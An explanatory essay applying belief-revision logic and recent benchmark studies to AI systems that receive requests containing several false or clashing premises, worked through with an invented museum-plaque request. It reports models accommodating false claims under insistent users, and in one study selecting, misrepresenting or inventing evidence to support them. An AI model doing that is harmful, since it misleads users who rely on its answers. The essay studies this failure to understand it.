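# Which Premise to Give Up When a Request Contains Several Falsehoods

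## Requests that rest on several false premises

A request to an AI system rests on claims, which are its premises. Someone who asks why a drug causes hair loss assumes that it does, and someone who asks for a speech on a colleague's retirement assumes that the colleague is retiring. The user may state a premise outright, but often the wording merely takes it for granted, and linguists then call it a presupposition. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) includes a test question about the year in which Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. The question relies on the absurd premise that she was his mother without stating it.

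In principle, a system can handle a single false premise fairly simply by noticing it, correcting it and answering what remains. Some requests contain several false premises. Others contain premises that no known fact refutes individually but that cannot all be true, and then someone has to choose which to give up. Logicians have studied that choice since the 1970s and 1980s under the name belief revision, the study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when they contradict each other or new information. They were mostly thinking of databases, legal codes and scientific theories.

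Suppose a museum employee types this:

> Write a plaque for our museum. Ana Ruiz founded it in 1950, so it turned 75 in 2025. She died in 1941, the year the Second World War ended. We marked its 40th anniversary in 1975.

The museum and Ana Ruiz are inventions. The request contains six premises that matter here:

- D: the founding took place in 1950.
- R: Ruiz was the founder.
- T: the museum turned 75 in 2025.
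- L: Ruiz died in 1941.
- W: the Second World War ended in 1941.
- A: the museum's 40th anniversary fell in 1975.

The user states D, R, T and L, and presupposes W and A in the phrases "the year the Second World War ended" and "its 40th anniversary".

### A false claim and a clash of claims

W is false. Any reference book will confirm that the war ended in 1945. W is a refuted premise, one that is false on its own given what people know about the world, so the system can correct it without looking at the rest of the request. The user may have the date of Ruiz's death right and the date of the war wrong, or may remember that she died in the year the war ended but have that year wrong. The second possibility makes L a little less certain.

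D, R and L have a different problem. They cannot all be true, because a woman who died in 1941 could not have founded a museum in 1950 in the ordinary sense of "founded", though a bequest of hers could have become a museum nine years later. Changing her death to 1945 would not remove the contradiction. D also conflicts with A, because a museum that opened in 1950 had its 40th anniversary in 1990. But a museum could have opened in 1950, a woman could have died in 1941, and no known fact shows which of these premises is wrong. Logicians call a contradictory group of premises a minimal conflict if dropping any one of them would remove the contradiction.

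*From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of the field by Almeida and Casals (2026), adapts a textbook case with the same structure. John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and the two men are compatriots. Then one learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil and is not a country. These new facts contradict none of the three earlier statements individually, but the five cannot all be true. One could doubt either birthplace or the shared nationality, and the geography gives no reason to choose one over the others.

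For the museum, the choice decides what goes on the wall. W has to go in every case. Beyond that, the user's premises allow three economical ways out:

| Given up | Kept | What the plaque can carry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D, and T with it | R, L, A | Ana Ruiz as founder, 1935, 90 years in 2025 |
| A and R | D, T, L | 1950, 75 years in 2025, no founder's name |
| A and L | D, R, T | Ana Ruiz as founder, 1950, 75 years in 2025, no date of death |

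Dropping D alone resolves both clashes. The 40th anniversary in 1975 then puts the founding in 1935, when Ruiz was alive, and everything else in the request fits except T, which the user inferred from D. Keeping D means giving up two other premises. One mistake is more likely than two, which favours 1935 but does not prove it. If the museum's founding deed is dated 1950, the anniversary is wrong and so is something about Ruiz. A system that guesses wrong may misdate the museum by fifteen years or leave its founder's name off the plaque. A system that corrects only the claim about the war would produce a plaque that is right about 1945 but names a founder who could not have founded the museum on the date given.

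### The vocabulary of belief change

The theory represents a person's beliefs in two ways. A belief base is a finite list of the sentences that a person holds in their own right. The base for the museum request is D, R, L, W and A. It excludes T because the user's "so" marks T as a conclusion from D. A belief set contains the base and everything that follows from it, including T and consequences that nobody would bother to write down, such as "either Ruiz or the mayor founded the museum".

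The base suits this request better. In base models, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes them, a merely derived belief goes automatically once it loses its support, so giving up D also removes T without a separate decision. A contradiction also does far less damage to a base than to a belief set. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the belief set of the museum request contains every sentence of the language, including the sentence that the museum stands on the Moon, and is identical to the belief set of any other contradictory request. Inconsistent bases can differ from one another, and this one still shows who died when.

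Theorists distinguish three operations on beliefs. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing: the user mentions that the museum stands on the harbour, and the list grows by one. Contraction gives up a sentence and adds nothing, as when a system strikes W and leaves the year of the war's end blank. It must also remove whatever would bring the sentence back. Nobody can give up "the museum turned 75 in 2025" and hold on to 1950. Revision adds a sentence and gives up whatever contradicts it, as when the system puts in 1945 and W has to leave. The standard theory builds revision out of contraction and expansion. With K for the belief set, p for the new sentence and ¬p for its negation, the rule is

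K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p,

which reads: first contract by the negation of p, then add p. If p is "the war ended in 1945", its negation follows from W, so W goes out before p comes in.

D, R and L need something slightly different, because the request is already inconsistent, without any new fact prompting the change. This repair is called consolidation, which means removing enough of the more dispensable members of a base to make it consistent.

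The theory grew out of both computer science and philosophy. In computer science, programmers needed procedures for updating databases, and Jon Doyle built truth maintenance systems (1979), programs that keep track of the reasons for each belief. Ronald Fagin, Jeffrey Ullman and Moshe Vardi added the idea of priorities among database entries in 1983. In philosophy, Isaac Levi set out many of the problems and much of the formal apparatus in the 1970s. Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson came to the subject from law, where they had studied what else a legislator must repeal to repeal one norm, and Peter Gärdenfors came from the logic of "if" sentences.

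Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson combined their work in *On the logic of theory change* (1985), and their initials gave the standard theory its name, AGM. Gärdenfors had already stated general postulates that any reasonable contraction should satisfy. Alchourrón and Makinson had studied one way of carrying out a contraction, which is to keep a largest possible part of the theory that no longer implies the unwanted sentence. The joint paper also allowed selecting several of those largest parts and keeping only what they have in common. The three proved that a contraction satisfies Gärdenfors's postulates if and only if it can be made in this way.

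The proof does not specify how to make the selection, which is the museum's whole difficulty. AGM theorists usually assume that beliefs are ordered by how reluctantly the agent gives them up, an ordering they call entrenchment. Almeida and Casals point out that the theory offers little guidance on how to obtain this ordering from users, data or experts.

### Whose beliefs change

The word "belief" suggests one believer, and here three bodies of claims are in play.

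The user's premises are D, R, T, L, W and A, and the user has probably never considered them together. On Levi's reading, a belief set contains what a person is committed to believing, whether or not the person has noticed. The museum employee is therefore committed to a contradiction, though they presumably don't believe one.

The system's knowledge includes the end of the war in 1945, some arithmetic and the fact that people cannot found museums after they die, but nothing about Ana Ruiz. W therefore conflicts with the system's knowledge. D, R and L conflict with each other, and the system needs only general truths to detect that conflict.

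The system also keeps a working list of claims that it treats as agreed in its reply, and it writes the plaque from them. Contraction and revision apply to this list. If the system gives up D, the model's weights don't change, and the user may still believe the 1950 date.

AGM revision always accepts the incoming sentence, a postulate called Success. If a designer treated the user's message as the input and the system's knowledge as the belief set, the system would accept the museum's claim that the war ended in 1941. That is one way to produce accommodation, which means answering as though a false premise were true. For W, the system's knowledge has to correct the user's premises instead. Many theorists doubt Success in general, and some have built models in which an agent can refuse an input. In Makinson's version (1997), a core of beliefs is immune to revision.

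A system can also show that it knows a premise is false and still keep it on the working list within the same reply. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a study of patients' questions to doctors, scored each model reply on whether it addressed a false assumption and, separately, on whether it accommodated one. A single reply can do both. In one case, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin and has a red toe asks how best to remove a splinter. A chatbot can warn her not to try and then give her the steps. In the museum example, the equivalent would be a note that 1950 cannot be right, followed by a plaque with 1950 on it.

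### How often this happens

About 13% of questions in ordinary use contain a false presupposition, by the best available estimate. Wang and colleagues wanted a realistic proportion because most test sets contain far more false presuppositions than real conversations do. They drew 500 random user messages ending in a question mark from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. One of the team labeled 100 of these, skipping messages that were not questions, were not in English or needed expert knowledge to judge. About 13 of the 100 had a false presupposition. Earlier samples of natural questions gave higher rates, 21% in one from 2021 and 25% in CREPE, a set from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

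The 13% is a rough estimate. With 100 questions, sampling error alone allows a range of about 8% to 21%. A second reader agreed with the first label 85% of the time, so about 15 questions were disputed, more than the 13 in the count. Discarding the questions that needed an expert may also have lowered the figure, and Wang and colleagues expect higher rates in medicine and law. Each question counted only once, however many false presuppositions it had.

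This sample could not have included the museum request, which has no question mark. Requests for a piece of writing carry presuppositions just as questions do, and models seem to handle them worse. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned some 13,000 claims into queries with five strengths of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations, and tested models from late 2025 on them. With reasoning switched on, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims across all five strengths. When the user demanded an article, they failed to challenge 37% to 70%.

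The evidence on how many false premises one request contains comes from medicine. Sambara and colleagues started from 33,090 exchanges on a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer patients. They used GPT-5 to pick out those in which the doctor had rejected the patient's premise and answered a different question from the one asked. That left 1,103 questions with 1,875 false assumptions, a mean of 1.7. Each question had between one and five, with a median of one, and at least a quarter had two or more.

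These questions were collected because a doctor had redirected them, so they don't give a base rate for false assumptions. The share that passed selection, about 3%, isn't a base rate either, because the rules excluded any exchange in which the doctor corrected the patient and still reasonably answered the original question. The collection does show that a second false assumption is common among questions that contain one. It may understate how common, since it counts only the assumptions that the doctor corrected.

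Neither team recorded whether a user's premises contradicted each other, so these figures don't show how often premises clash as D, R and L do. The medical count also depends on how claims are separated. The extraction step sometimes split a patient's belief that either one thing or another had caused the symptoms into two assumptions, and Sambara and colleagues had to use a language model to rejoin them.

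## Listing the premises and what depends on what

To test the museum employee's claims, a system first has to write them down as separate sentences. The statements are easy to copy out, but the presuppositions take more work because the employee never asserted them. The dependencies also take more work because people rarely say which of their claims depend on which others.

### Words that carry a presupposition

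Linguists call a word or construction that regularly brings a presupposition with it a trigger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists ten classes and calls them a small sample. These turn up often in requests:

- Definite descriptions. "The museum's east wing" presupposes that the museum has an east wing.
- Verbs of stopping and continuing. "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them.
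- Time clauses with "since", "before" or "after". "Attendance has doubled since the café opened" presupposes that the café opened.
- Question words. "Who did Jane talk to?" presupposes that Jane talked to someone. "Why" presupposes everything that follows it, so a user who asks why attendance fell takes the fall for granted.

The standard test for a presupposition is to negate the sentence, or turn it into a question, and see which inferences remain. "She did not die in 1941, the year the Second World War ended" still commits the speaker to W, the false date for the end of the war, but not to L, the claim that Ruiz died in 1941. The encyclopedia recommends trying several such changes, because some inferences remain after only one of them. "The pie isn't tasty" suggests that the speaker has tried the pie, but "Is the pie tasty?" doesn't.

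A list of trigger words would miss premise A, that the 40th anniversary fell in 1975. The words "its 40th anniversary" presuppose only that the museum had one. The year comes from the expectation that people celebrate an anniversary when it falls. *CREPE* (2022) separates such pragmatic presuppositions, which depend on context and on what speakers expect of each other, from those that a particular word triggers. A system that relied on triggers alone would therefore never detect that A conflicts with the founding date of 1950.

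Trigger lists also produce too many premises, because a speaker can cancel a presupposition. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone asks whether the knave stole the tarts and immediately answers that no knave exists. A program that lists a presupposition for every trigger would wrongly list the knave's existence as something this speaker believes.

### Whether the wording hides the falsehood

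Some triggers might hide a false claim better than others. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025), which introduced the FLEX benchmark, tested this with 1,104 German prompts. Every prompt presupposed the false claim that a leading politician had been active at another party's conference. One was a question about whether the audience had not applauded after Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, gave a speech at the Christian Democrats' conference.

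The team combined 23 triggers of seven types with three embeddings (a question, a negation and a modal such as "possibly"), two levels of probability and eight pairings of parties. In the probable scenarios, the politician did something normal for a conference, such as giving a speech, and in the improbable ones, the politician did karaoke or a magic show. Three models answered every prompt three times, and seven annotators judged the answers.

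| Model | Rejected the false claim | Accommodated it | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.4% | 91.5% | 6.1% |

Probability was the only factor that clearly affected every type of answer from both GPT-4o and Llama. Mistral accommodated almost everything, so it was left out of the finer analysis. GPT-4o rejected 94% of the improbable claims and accommodated about 2%, while it rejected 74% of the probable ones and accommodated about 18%.

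Trigger type mattered less, and its effect was inconsistent. GPT-4o's rejection rate ranged from 74% for possessives to 90% for verbs like "stop", but its answers to possessives were often merely unclear, and it accommodated false claims most often after factive verbs such as "regret" (14%). With the other factors controlled for, trigger type had no significant effect on how often either model rejected or accommodated a claim. The embedding made no difference to GPT-4o, but Llama rejected 21% of the false claims in plain questions and 9% under a modal.

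So a short list of dangerous words would not help an extractor much. It is most likely to miss plausible false claims, and a founding in 1950 and a death in 1941 are both plausible. The experiment is limited because each prompt contained one blatant falsehood, the models date from 2024, and the team expected people to reject every claim but ran no human comparison. Sathyanathan and colleagues found, though, that newer reasoning models were only 2% to 11% more accurate than models without reasoning, and that a more strongly worded presupposition still affected their answers.

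### Turning the wording into a list

Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, built an extractor from triggers. A parser turned each question into a grammatical tree, and a rule for each trigger turned part of the tree into a sentence. For example, "Which philosopher advocated the idea of return to nature" became "some philosopher advocated the idea of return to nature". A definite description yielded two claims, that the thing exists and that the context contains only one such thing.

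The program produced 162 claims from 53 questions, about three per question. One member of the team checked them and found that 134 (83%) were real presuppositions. Another 18 were ungrammatical, and the questions did not presuppose the remaining 10. The rule for possessives, for example, turned "Bachelor's degree" into the claim that someone called Bachelor has a degree. This check can't measure how many premises the program missed.

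Later systems use a language model to extract presuppositions. Wang and colleagues describe the usual pipeline, in which a system lists the presuppositions, checks each one, usually against source documents, and writes an answer from the results. In one variant the model first rewrites the question as a statement. The worked example in the prompt from *PreWoMe* (2023), a system for questions that need long answers, is a muddled question about when the Great Depression began before the First World War. The example lists four claims in the question: there was a Great Depression, there was a First World War, the Depression began before the war, and the question has one clear answer.

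Wang and colleagues blame the checking step for the pipelines' weakness on ordinary questions. But they tested that step on correct presuppositions supplied in advance, so we can learn little from their result about how good the extraction is. The lists are also flat, so the *PreWoMe* example doesn't record that the third claim needs the first two, or that the fourth can't be true if the third is false.

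### Premises that appear partway through

Some premises become clear only after someone has answered part of the question. If the employee had written that Ruiz died "in the year the Second World War ended" instead of "in 1945", a system would have to look up the year before it could determine that she did not found a museum in 1950.

*MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) collects 700 questions that need intermediate steps and contain a false premise. One asks for the Iranian who won the men's 125 kg freestyle wrestling title at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. Nemati first carried it in Rio in 2016, where Iran's only freestyle gold went to Hassan Yazdani at 74 kg, so the premise that an Iranian won at 125 kg is false.

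The collection covers seven countries and ten subjects, with ten questions for each combination. Claude 3.5 Haiku drafted the questions from Wikipedia pages, one reviewer selected and reworked them, and a second checked that each contained a falsehood. Every question came with three plausible wrong answers and the option "I do not know", which was the only acceptable choice. A model that chose it then had to say whether it lacked the knowledge or thought the question contained false information. Six models took the test in February 2025:

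| Model | Chose "I do not know" | Justification score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 46% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 29% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 5% | 6% |

Random guessing among the four options would have produced "I do not know" 25% of the time, so only Claude clearly beat guessing. The justification score is presumably a share of the "I do not know" answers, since for GPT-4o and DeepSeek it is higher than the rate of those answers. If so, Claude recognized the false premise in about 11% of all the questions, and no other model did so in more than 8%.

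The multiple-choice format may partly explain the poor results, because a model that noticed the falsehood could not say so directly. But when Shafiei and colleagues asked four of the models for a free answer with an explanation, accuracy stayed about the same for Claude (46%) and GPT-4o (20%), and fell to 18% for Gemini.

Newer models still struggle with chains like these. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 889 unanswerable questions with the fault at the start, in the middle or at the end of the chain. The fault was a false premise in 486 of them, and an unknowable answer or missing context in the rest. The models could search a copy of Wikipedia but had their reasoning modes switched off. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, declined for the right reason on 42.9% of the questions. Its rate was 30% when the fault came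 at the start, 31% in the middle and 55% at the end. All ten models did best on faults at the end.

Xie and colleagues think that plausible later steps hide an early fault. If so, a system should identify the claims that other claims rest on and check those first.

### Links between a claim and its support

Doyle's truth maintenance system (1979) records which claims depend on which. Each claim has a node with a list of justifications, which record the other claims that support it. The program labels a node "in" if at least one of its justifications currently holds, and "out" otherwise. When a claim's label changes, the program follows the links and updates every claim that depended on it. Almeida and Casals count finding the beliefs that have lost their support, and passing the change along, as one of the basic jobs of belief revision in AI.

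In the museum request, D (the founding in 1950) is in because the user stated it. T (75 years in 2025) is justified only by D and some arithmetic, so if D goes out, T does too. But if the employee also mentions a banner from 2025 that read "75 years", T has a second justification and stays in when D goes out. Subtracting 75 from 2025 then gives 1950, which brings D back in.

Since the arithmetic works in both directions, a carelessly written program could let D support T and T support D, and both would stay in after the user had withdrawn them. Doyle's system accepts only support that isn't circular.

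A justification can also require that some other claim be out, and A can be justified this way. The system can assume that the museum counts its anniversaries from its own founding as long as nothing suggests another starting date. If a program from 1975 showed that the party marked 40 years of the collection, begun in 1935, the system would drop the assumption, and A and D would no longer conflict.

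### Same beliefs, different bases

A belief base serves much the same purpose by leaving derived claims off the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the advantage with two people, Abe and Bob. Let p be the claim that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry, and q the claim that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds p and q independently. Bob holds p and that q is true if and only if p is (p ↔ q).

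Abe's and Bob's bases have the same consequences, so the two have the same belief set. Then both learn that the party will not support the subsidy. Abe replaces p with ¬p and keeps q, so he still expects Ms. Smith to vote for the subsidy. Bob also replaces p with ¬p but keeps the link between p and q, so he now expects her not to.

Theorists can handle this case without bases by giving Abe and Bob the same belief set but different rules for choosing what to keep. Abe's rule favors q over the link, and Bob's favors the link over q. But someone would have to supply those rules for each user, and a single request gives very little evidence for what they should be. The word "so" is some evidence about how this employee came to believe T, and a base can record that evidence by leaving T out.

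In the steel subsidy example, Abe can give up the link between the party's position and Ms. Smith's vote, because it is only a belief about politics, but the link in the museum example is subtraction, which nobody can give up. So if T is on the list in its own right, a system that gives up D also has to give up T and count it as a second loss.

### How the grain of the list decides the outcome

That extra loss is enough to change which repair looks best. The table compares three ways of listing the same sentences, leaving out W because it must be given up in any case. F is the single claim "Ana Ruiz founded the museum in 1950", which combines D and R.

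| How the list treats the claims | Minimal conflicts | Smallest repairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T follows from D and is not listed | {D, R, L}, {D, A} | {D} |
| T is a separate claim | {D, R, L}, {D, A}, {T, R, L}, {T, A} | {D, T}, {R, A}, {L, A} |
| F replaces D and R, and T follows from F | {F, L}, {F, A} | {F} |

If T is left off the list, giving up D alone is still the smallest repair. If T is listed separately, giving up D and T counts as two premises, the same as giving up R and A or L and A. The three repairs then tie, even though the user typed exactly the same words, and the argument that one mistake is more likely than two no longer favors 1935.

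The tie would be right if the employee had two separate sources for 1950, such as a file with the founding date and a banner from the 75th birthday. It is wrong if the employee subtracted 75 from 2025, because the list then counts one piece of evidence twice. "So" suggests subtraction, but people use the word loosely, and the system could ask the employee.

A list that is too coarse causes a different problem, because the repair can remove more than it needs to. The employee wrote the founder and the date in one clause, so an extractor that works clause by clause would produce the single premise F. The smallest repair is then to drop F, which takes Ruiz off the plaque along with the date, even though R is consistent with a founding in 1935. If D and R are listed separately, the repair can drop D and keep R.

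Splitting can wrongly divide a single premise. When Sambara and colleagues had GPT-5 list patients' false assumptions one per line, it split some single "X or Y" assumptions into two items, which the team had to merge.

The extractor can split a claim joined by "and" without changing what the user said, because anyone who asserts both parts asserts each of them. But splitting a claim joined by "or" attributes to the user claims they never made. If the museum employee had written that Ruiz died in 1941 or 1942, and the extractor had listed each year as a separate claim, the extractor would have created a contradiction, and the system would look for a premise to give up.

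## Accepting or rejecting one premise at a time

The simplest policy is for a system to accept or reject each premise in turn. This works for W, the claim that the Second World War ended in 1941, because any reference book refutes it. It works much less well for D, R and L (a founding in 1950, by Ruiz, who died in 1941), because each could be true on its own. In AGM, the agent can't reject even a single premise, because the Success postulate requires it to accept every incoming sentence.

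### Believing whatever comes in

In symbols, Success is

p ∈ K ∗ p.

The Success postulate requires a belief set revised by p to contain p, whatever p is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Success the most controversial of the six basic postulates for revision.

If a designer treats the system's own knowledge as K, W replaces the 1945 date, and the system also answers incorrectly when the employee later asks how long the war lasted.

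The result is worse if the designer enters D, R and L as a single sentence, saying that Ruiz founded the museum in 1950 and died in 1941. That sentence is logically consistent on its own and contradictory only in combination with the general truth that dead people don't found museums. Success requires the system to accept the whole sentence, and another postulate, Consistency, forbids a contradictory result, so the system has to give up the general truth and believe that Ruiz founded a museum nine years after her death. The designer could protect the general truth by building it into the logic, but then the incoming sentence is inconsistent, and accepting it, as Success requires, produces a belief set that contains every sentence in the language.

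Adding the premises one at a time avoids this, but the result then depends on the order in which the employee typed them. D and R came first, then L, then A (the 40th anniversary in 1975). When L arrives, the system has to drop D or R. If it drops D, A fits with the remaining premises, and the plaque can give 1935 with Ruiz as founder. If it drops R, D still contradicts A, so D is dropped too when A arrives. The plaque then names no founder, even though R is consistent with L and A. If the employee had mentioned 1950 last, that date would have stayed, because Success always keeps the newest premise.

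### Rules that allow a refusal

Theorists have built several kinds of revision without Success, which they call non-prioritized because a new sentence gets no special priority for being new.

Semi-revision adds the sentence first and repairs the damage afterwards. For a belief base A, the rule is

A ? p = (A +′ p)!

where +′ puts p on the list without working out its consequences, and the exclamation mark stands for consolidation. A sentence that contradicts earlier beliefs survives only if it has more epistemic value than they do, meaning that it is more useful in inquiry or deliberation. W loses to 1945 on this test. But nothing so far gives L more or less value than D and R, and in a tie semi-revision rejects the newcomer. L would go, then A, and the plaque would carry Ruiz and 1950 with no date of death. So from the same message AGM revision can produce 1935 and semi-revision 1950, and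 the difference comes entirely from a rule about who spoke first.

This recipe needs a belief base, because all contradictory belief sets are identical and so can't be used to work out which sentences to remove. For belief sets, theorists usually decide first whether to accept the sentence and revise only if they accept it.

In Makinson's screened revision, that decision depends on a protected core, a set X of sentences that the designer chooses. The system revises its beliefs K by p if p is consistent with the core beliefs it holds, which are those in both X and K, and otherwise changes nothing. For the museum, the core might contain the 1945 date, the arithmetic of anniversaries and the fact that dead people cannot found anything. The system would reject W because it contradicts this core. D, R, L and A are each consistent with the core, so the system would accept each one and drop any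 unprotected premise that it contradicts. So the result again depends on the order in which the premises were typed.

The core should be large enough to keep users from overwriting facts but small enough to let the system accept news. If designers protected everything that a language model learned in training, the system would reject a user's correct report that a country had elected a new president last week.

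Credibility-limited revision replaces the core with a set C of credible sentences. If p is in C, the system revises by p in the usual way; otherwise its beliefs stay the same. Theorists have studied many ways of choosing C. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) uses an ordering of possible situations. The system looks for the best situations in which the input is true, and ignores the input if the ordering yields none. This gives up Success to keep the beliefs consistent.

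A system that ignores a whole input can lose good information. The employee wrote "She died in 1941, the year the Second World War ended" as one sentence. If a system treats L and W as one input, that input isn't credible, so the system discards the date of Ruiz's death along with the mistake about the war.

Selective revision accepts part of an input. Its rule is

K ∘ p = K ∗ f(p)

where f is a function that replaces p with the part the system is prepared to believe. Normally f(p) has to follow from p, so that the system never credits the user with anything they didn't say. Given "L and W", f can return L alone. But L isn't the only thing that follows. If Ruiz died in 1941 and the war ended in 1941, then she died in the year the war ended, and f could return that instead. Together with the system's own knowledge, it puts her death in 1945. A cautious f could return "she died in 1941 or in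 the year the war ended", which also follows and leaves both years open. The rule doesn't say which f to use. Asking for the most informative acceptable part doesn't choose between 1941 and 1945 either, because neither reading implies the other. Whichever year the system picks, Ruiz was dead before 1950, and the clash with D and R remains.

Aravanis and Koutras (2026), in *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update*, apply the same idea to instructions. Someone tells a robot to move a cup to a table and fill it, but the cup may be broken. A theory with Success might have the robot believe that it has filled a broken cup. One credibility-limited rule discards the possibility that the cup is broken, and another has the robot leave the cup where it is. Under their selective rule, the robot weakens the instruction separately for each possible situation, so it moves and fills an intact cup but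 only moves a broken one. Their theory covers update, in which the world changes, while the museum employee is describing a fixed past. The two requests are still similar, because a system can write most of a plaque when one of the claims behind it is false.

A user can also ask the system to drop the 1945 date without offering another, which is a request for contraction. The Success postulate for contraction requires the agent to give up any sentence it is asked to, unless that sentence is a logical truth. Shielded contraction drops this requirement by having the designer list the sentences that the agent may retract. A request to retract anything else has no effect. Merging gives neither party priority, so revising the system's beliefs by the user's gives the same result as revising the user's by the system's. That may suit two colleagues who disagree, but it's a poor way to settle a well-documented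 date.

### How strongly the user states the claim

All these rules depend on a separate judgement of what is credible or valuable. In a chatbot, the language model has to make that judgement, and the wording of the request affects it.

Sathyanathan and colleagues measured this effect by wording each claim at five levels of strength. The claims came from three collections: 10,418 from a game in which people wrote tricky statements based on Wikipedia, 1,945 about health and 693 from scientific papers. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile. At the weakest level, the user asks whether this is true. At the second, the user says they have heard the claim, and at the third, that it is widely accepted. At the fourth, the user mentions credible sources and asks for help with an article confirming the claim. At the fifth, the user orders a report confirming it.

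A language model, GPT-OSS 20B, judged whether each answer agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. On about 400 answers that three people had also labeled, it matched the majority label well (an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect). An answer to a false claim counted as accurate only if it disagreed. These are the rates for the models with reasoning switched on:

| Model | Neutral question | Mild | "Widely accepted" | Article request | Report demand |
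| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 79% | 76% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 78% | 75% | 68% | 61% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79% | 71% | 67% | 61% | 63% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 79% | 71% | 68% | 61% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 80% | 71% | 70% | 60% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 79% | 69% | 63% | 50% | 30% |

Averaged over the five levels, this gives the 26% to 42% of false claims left unchallenged. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed more with both true and false claims as the user became more insistent. Its accuracy on true claims rose from 80% for the neutral question to 91% for the report demand, while its accuracy on false claims fell from 84% to 59%. An insistent user thus moves the model some way toward Success, under which every claim is accepted, rather than simply making it worse at telling true from false.

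Reasoning sometimes had the opposite effect. It raised Qwen 3 8B's accuracy on false claims from 55% to 67% but lowered its accuracy on true claims from 77% to 70%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both, mostly on true claims.

Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 answers in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim after reasoning about it. The model had expressed doubt in its reasoning in 57% of them. In 43% it had selected or misrepresented facts to support the claim, and in about 12% it had invented evidence, almost always when the user wanted an article or a report. The employee who requests a plaque also wants a piece of writing. However, the employee mentions the end of the war only in passing, while the false claim was always the topic in this experiment.

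### Catching falsehoods by doubting everything

A designer might conclude that models should be more suspicious. Wang and colleagues tested what suspicion costs, by measuring how models handle ordinary questions as well as questions with false presuppositions. They used four benchmarks:

- (QA)² contains real search-engine queries, such as one that takes it for granted that the Titanic was built in Southampton.
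- *CREPE* contains questions from a Reddit forum.
- Syn-QA² pairs true and false questions, made by swapping a person or thing in a database of facts. The question about Anne Frank giving birth to Goethe comes from here.
- Cancer-Myth contains cancer questions that a language model wrote from 994 common myths and physicians checked.

Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of method against a baseline of plain answering, with no mention of false presuppositions. Some prompts warned the model to look for errors, and one, FP Identification, first asked it whether the question contained a false assumption. They also tested extract-and-check pipelines such as *PreWoMe*, and GEPA, a procedure in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt in response to feedback. They ran GEPA once on false-presupposition questions alone and once on questions with and without false presuppositions.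 They also tried switching off particular attention heads, which are internal components of a model, and fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on examples.

Gemini 3 Flash scored every answer from 1 to 5. For a question with a false presupposition, 5 meant a clear correction with reasons. For an ordinary question, 5 meant a direct answer without needless doubt, and 1 meant telling the user that a true premise was false. Three graduate students scored a sample from three of the four benchmarks, leaving out Cancer-Myth because it needs medical expertise. Gemini agreed with the students at least as well as they agreed with each other.

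In almost every setting, methods that did better on false presuppositions did worse on ordinary questions. The published scores for Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth, without any retrieved passages, give these averages:

| Method | False presupposition | Ordinary question | Weighted, 13% false | Beats plain answering above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain answering | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 | – |
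| Prompt tuned on both kinds | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 | 12% false |
| Extract and check | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.80 | 50% false |
| *PreWoMe* | 4.52 | 3.64 | 3.75 | 37% false |
| Prompt tuned on false ones only | 4.90 | 2.56 | 2.86 | 47% false |
| FP Identification | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 | 60% false |

The weighted column uses the 13% estimate, adding 0.13 times the score on false-presupposition questions to 0.87 times the score on ordinary ones. By this measure, Wang and colleagues found that plain answering was the best method and FP Identification the worst. Plain answering scores well because it almost never corrects anyone. It ignored or reinforced the myth in 69% of the cancer questions that contained one. Only the prompt tuned on both kinds of question ties with plain answering, and the tie holds when scores are averaged over all the settings for retrieved evidence.

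The last column shows how common false-presupposition questions would have to be for each method to outperform plain answering. *PreWoMe* would need a share of 37%, which is far above 13% but might be possible in medicine, where Wang and colleagues expect a higher rate.

The weighting also assumes that points lost on the two kinds of question matter equally. In one Cancer-Myth question, someone whose nephew has retinoblastoma, an eye cancer, asks about guide dogs for children who lose their sight to it. An unnecessary doubt would waste a little of this user's time, but leaving a myth uncorrected could affect how they think about treatment. If points lost on false presuppositions mattered about four times as much, *PreWoMe* would score better overall even at 13%. That weight seems reasonable for cancer questions but excessive for trivia.

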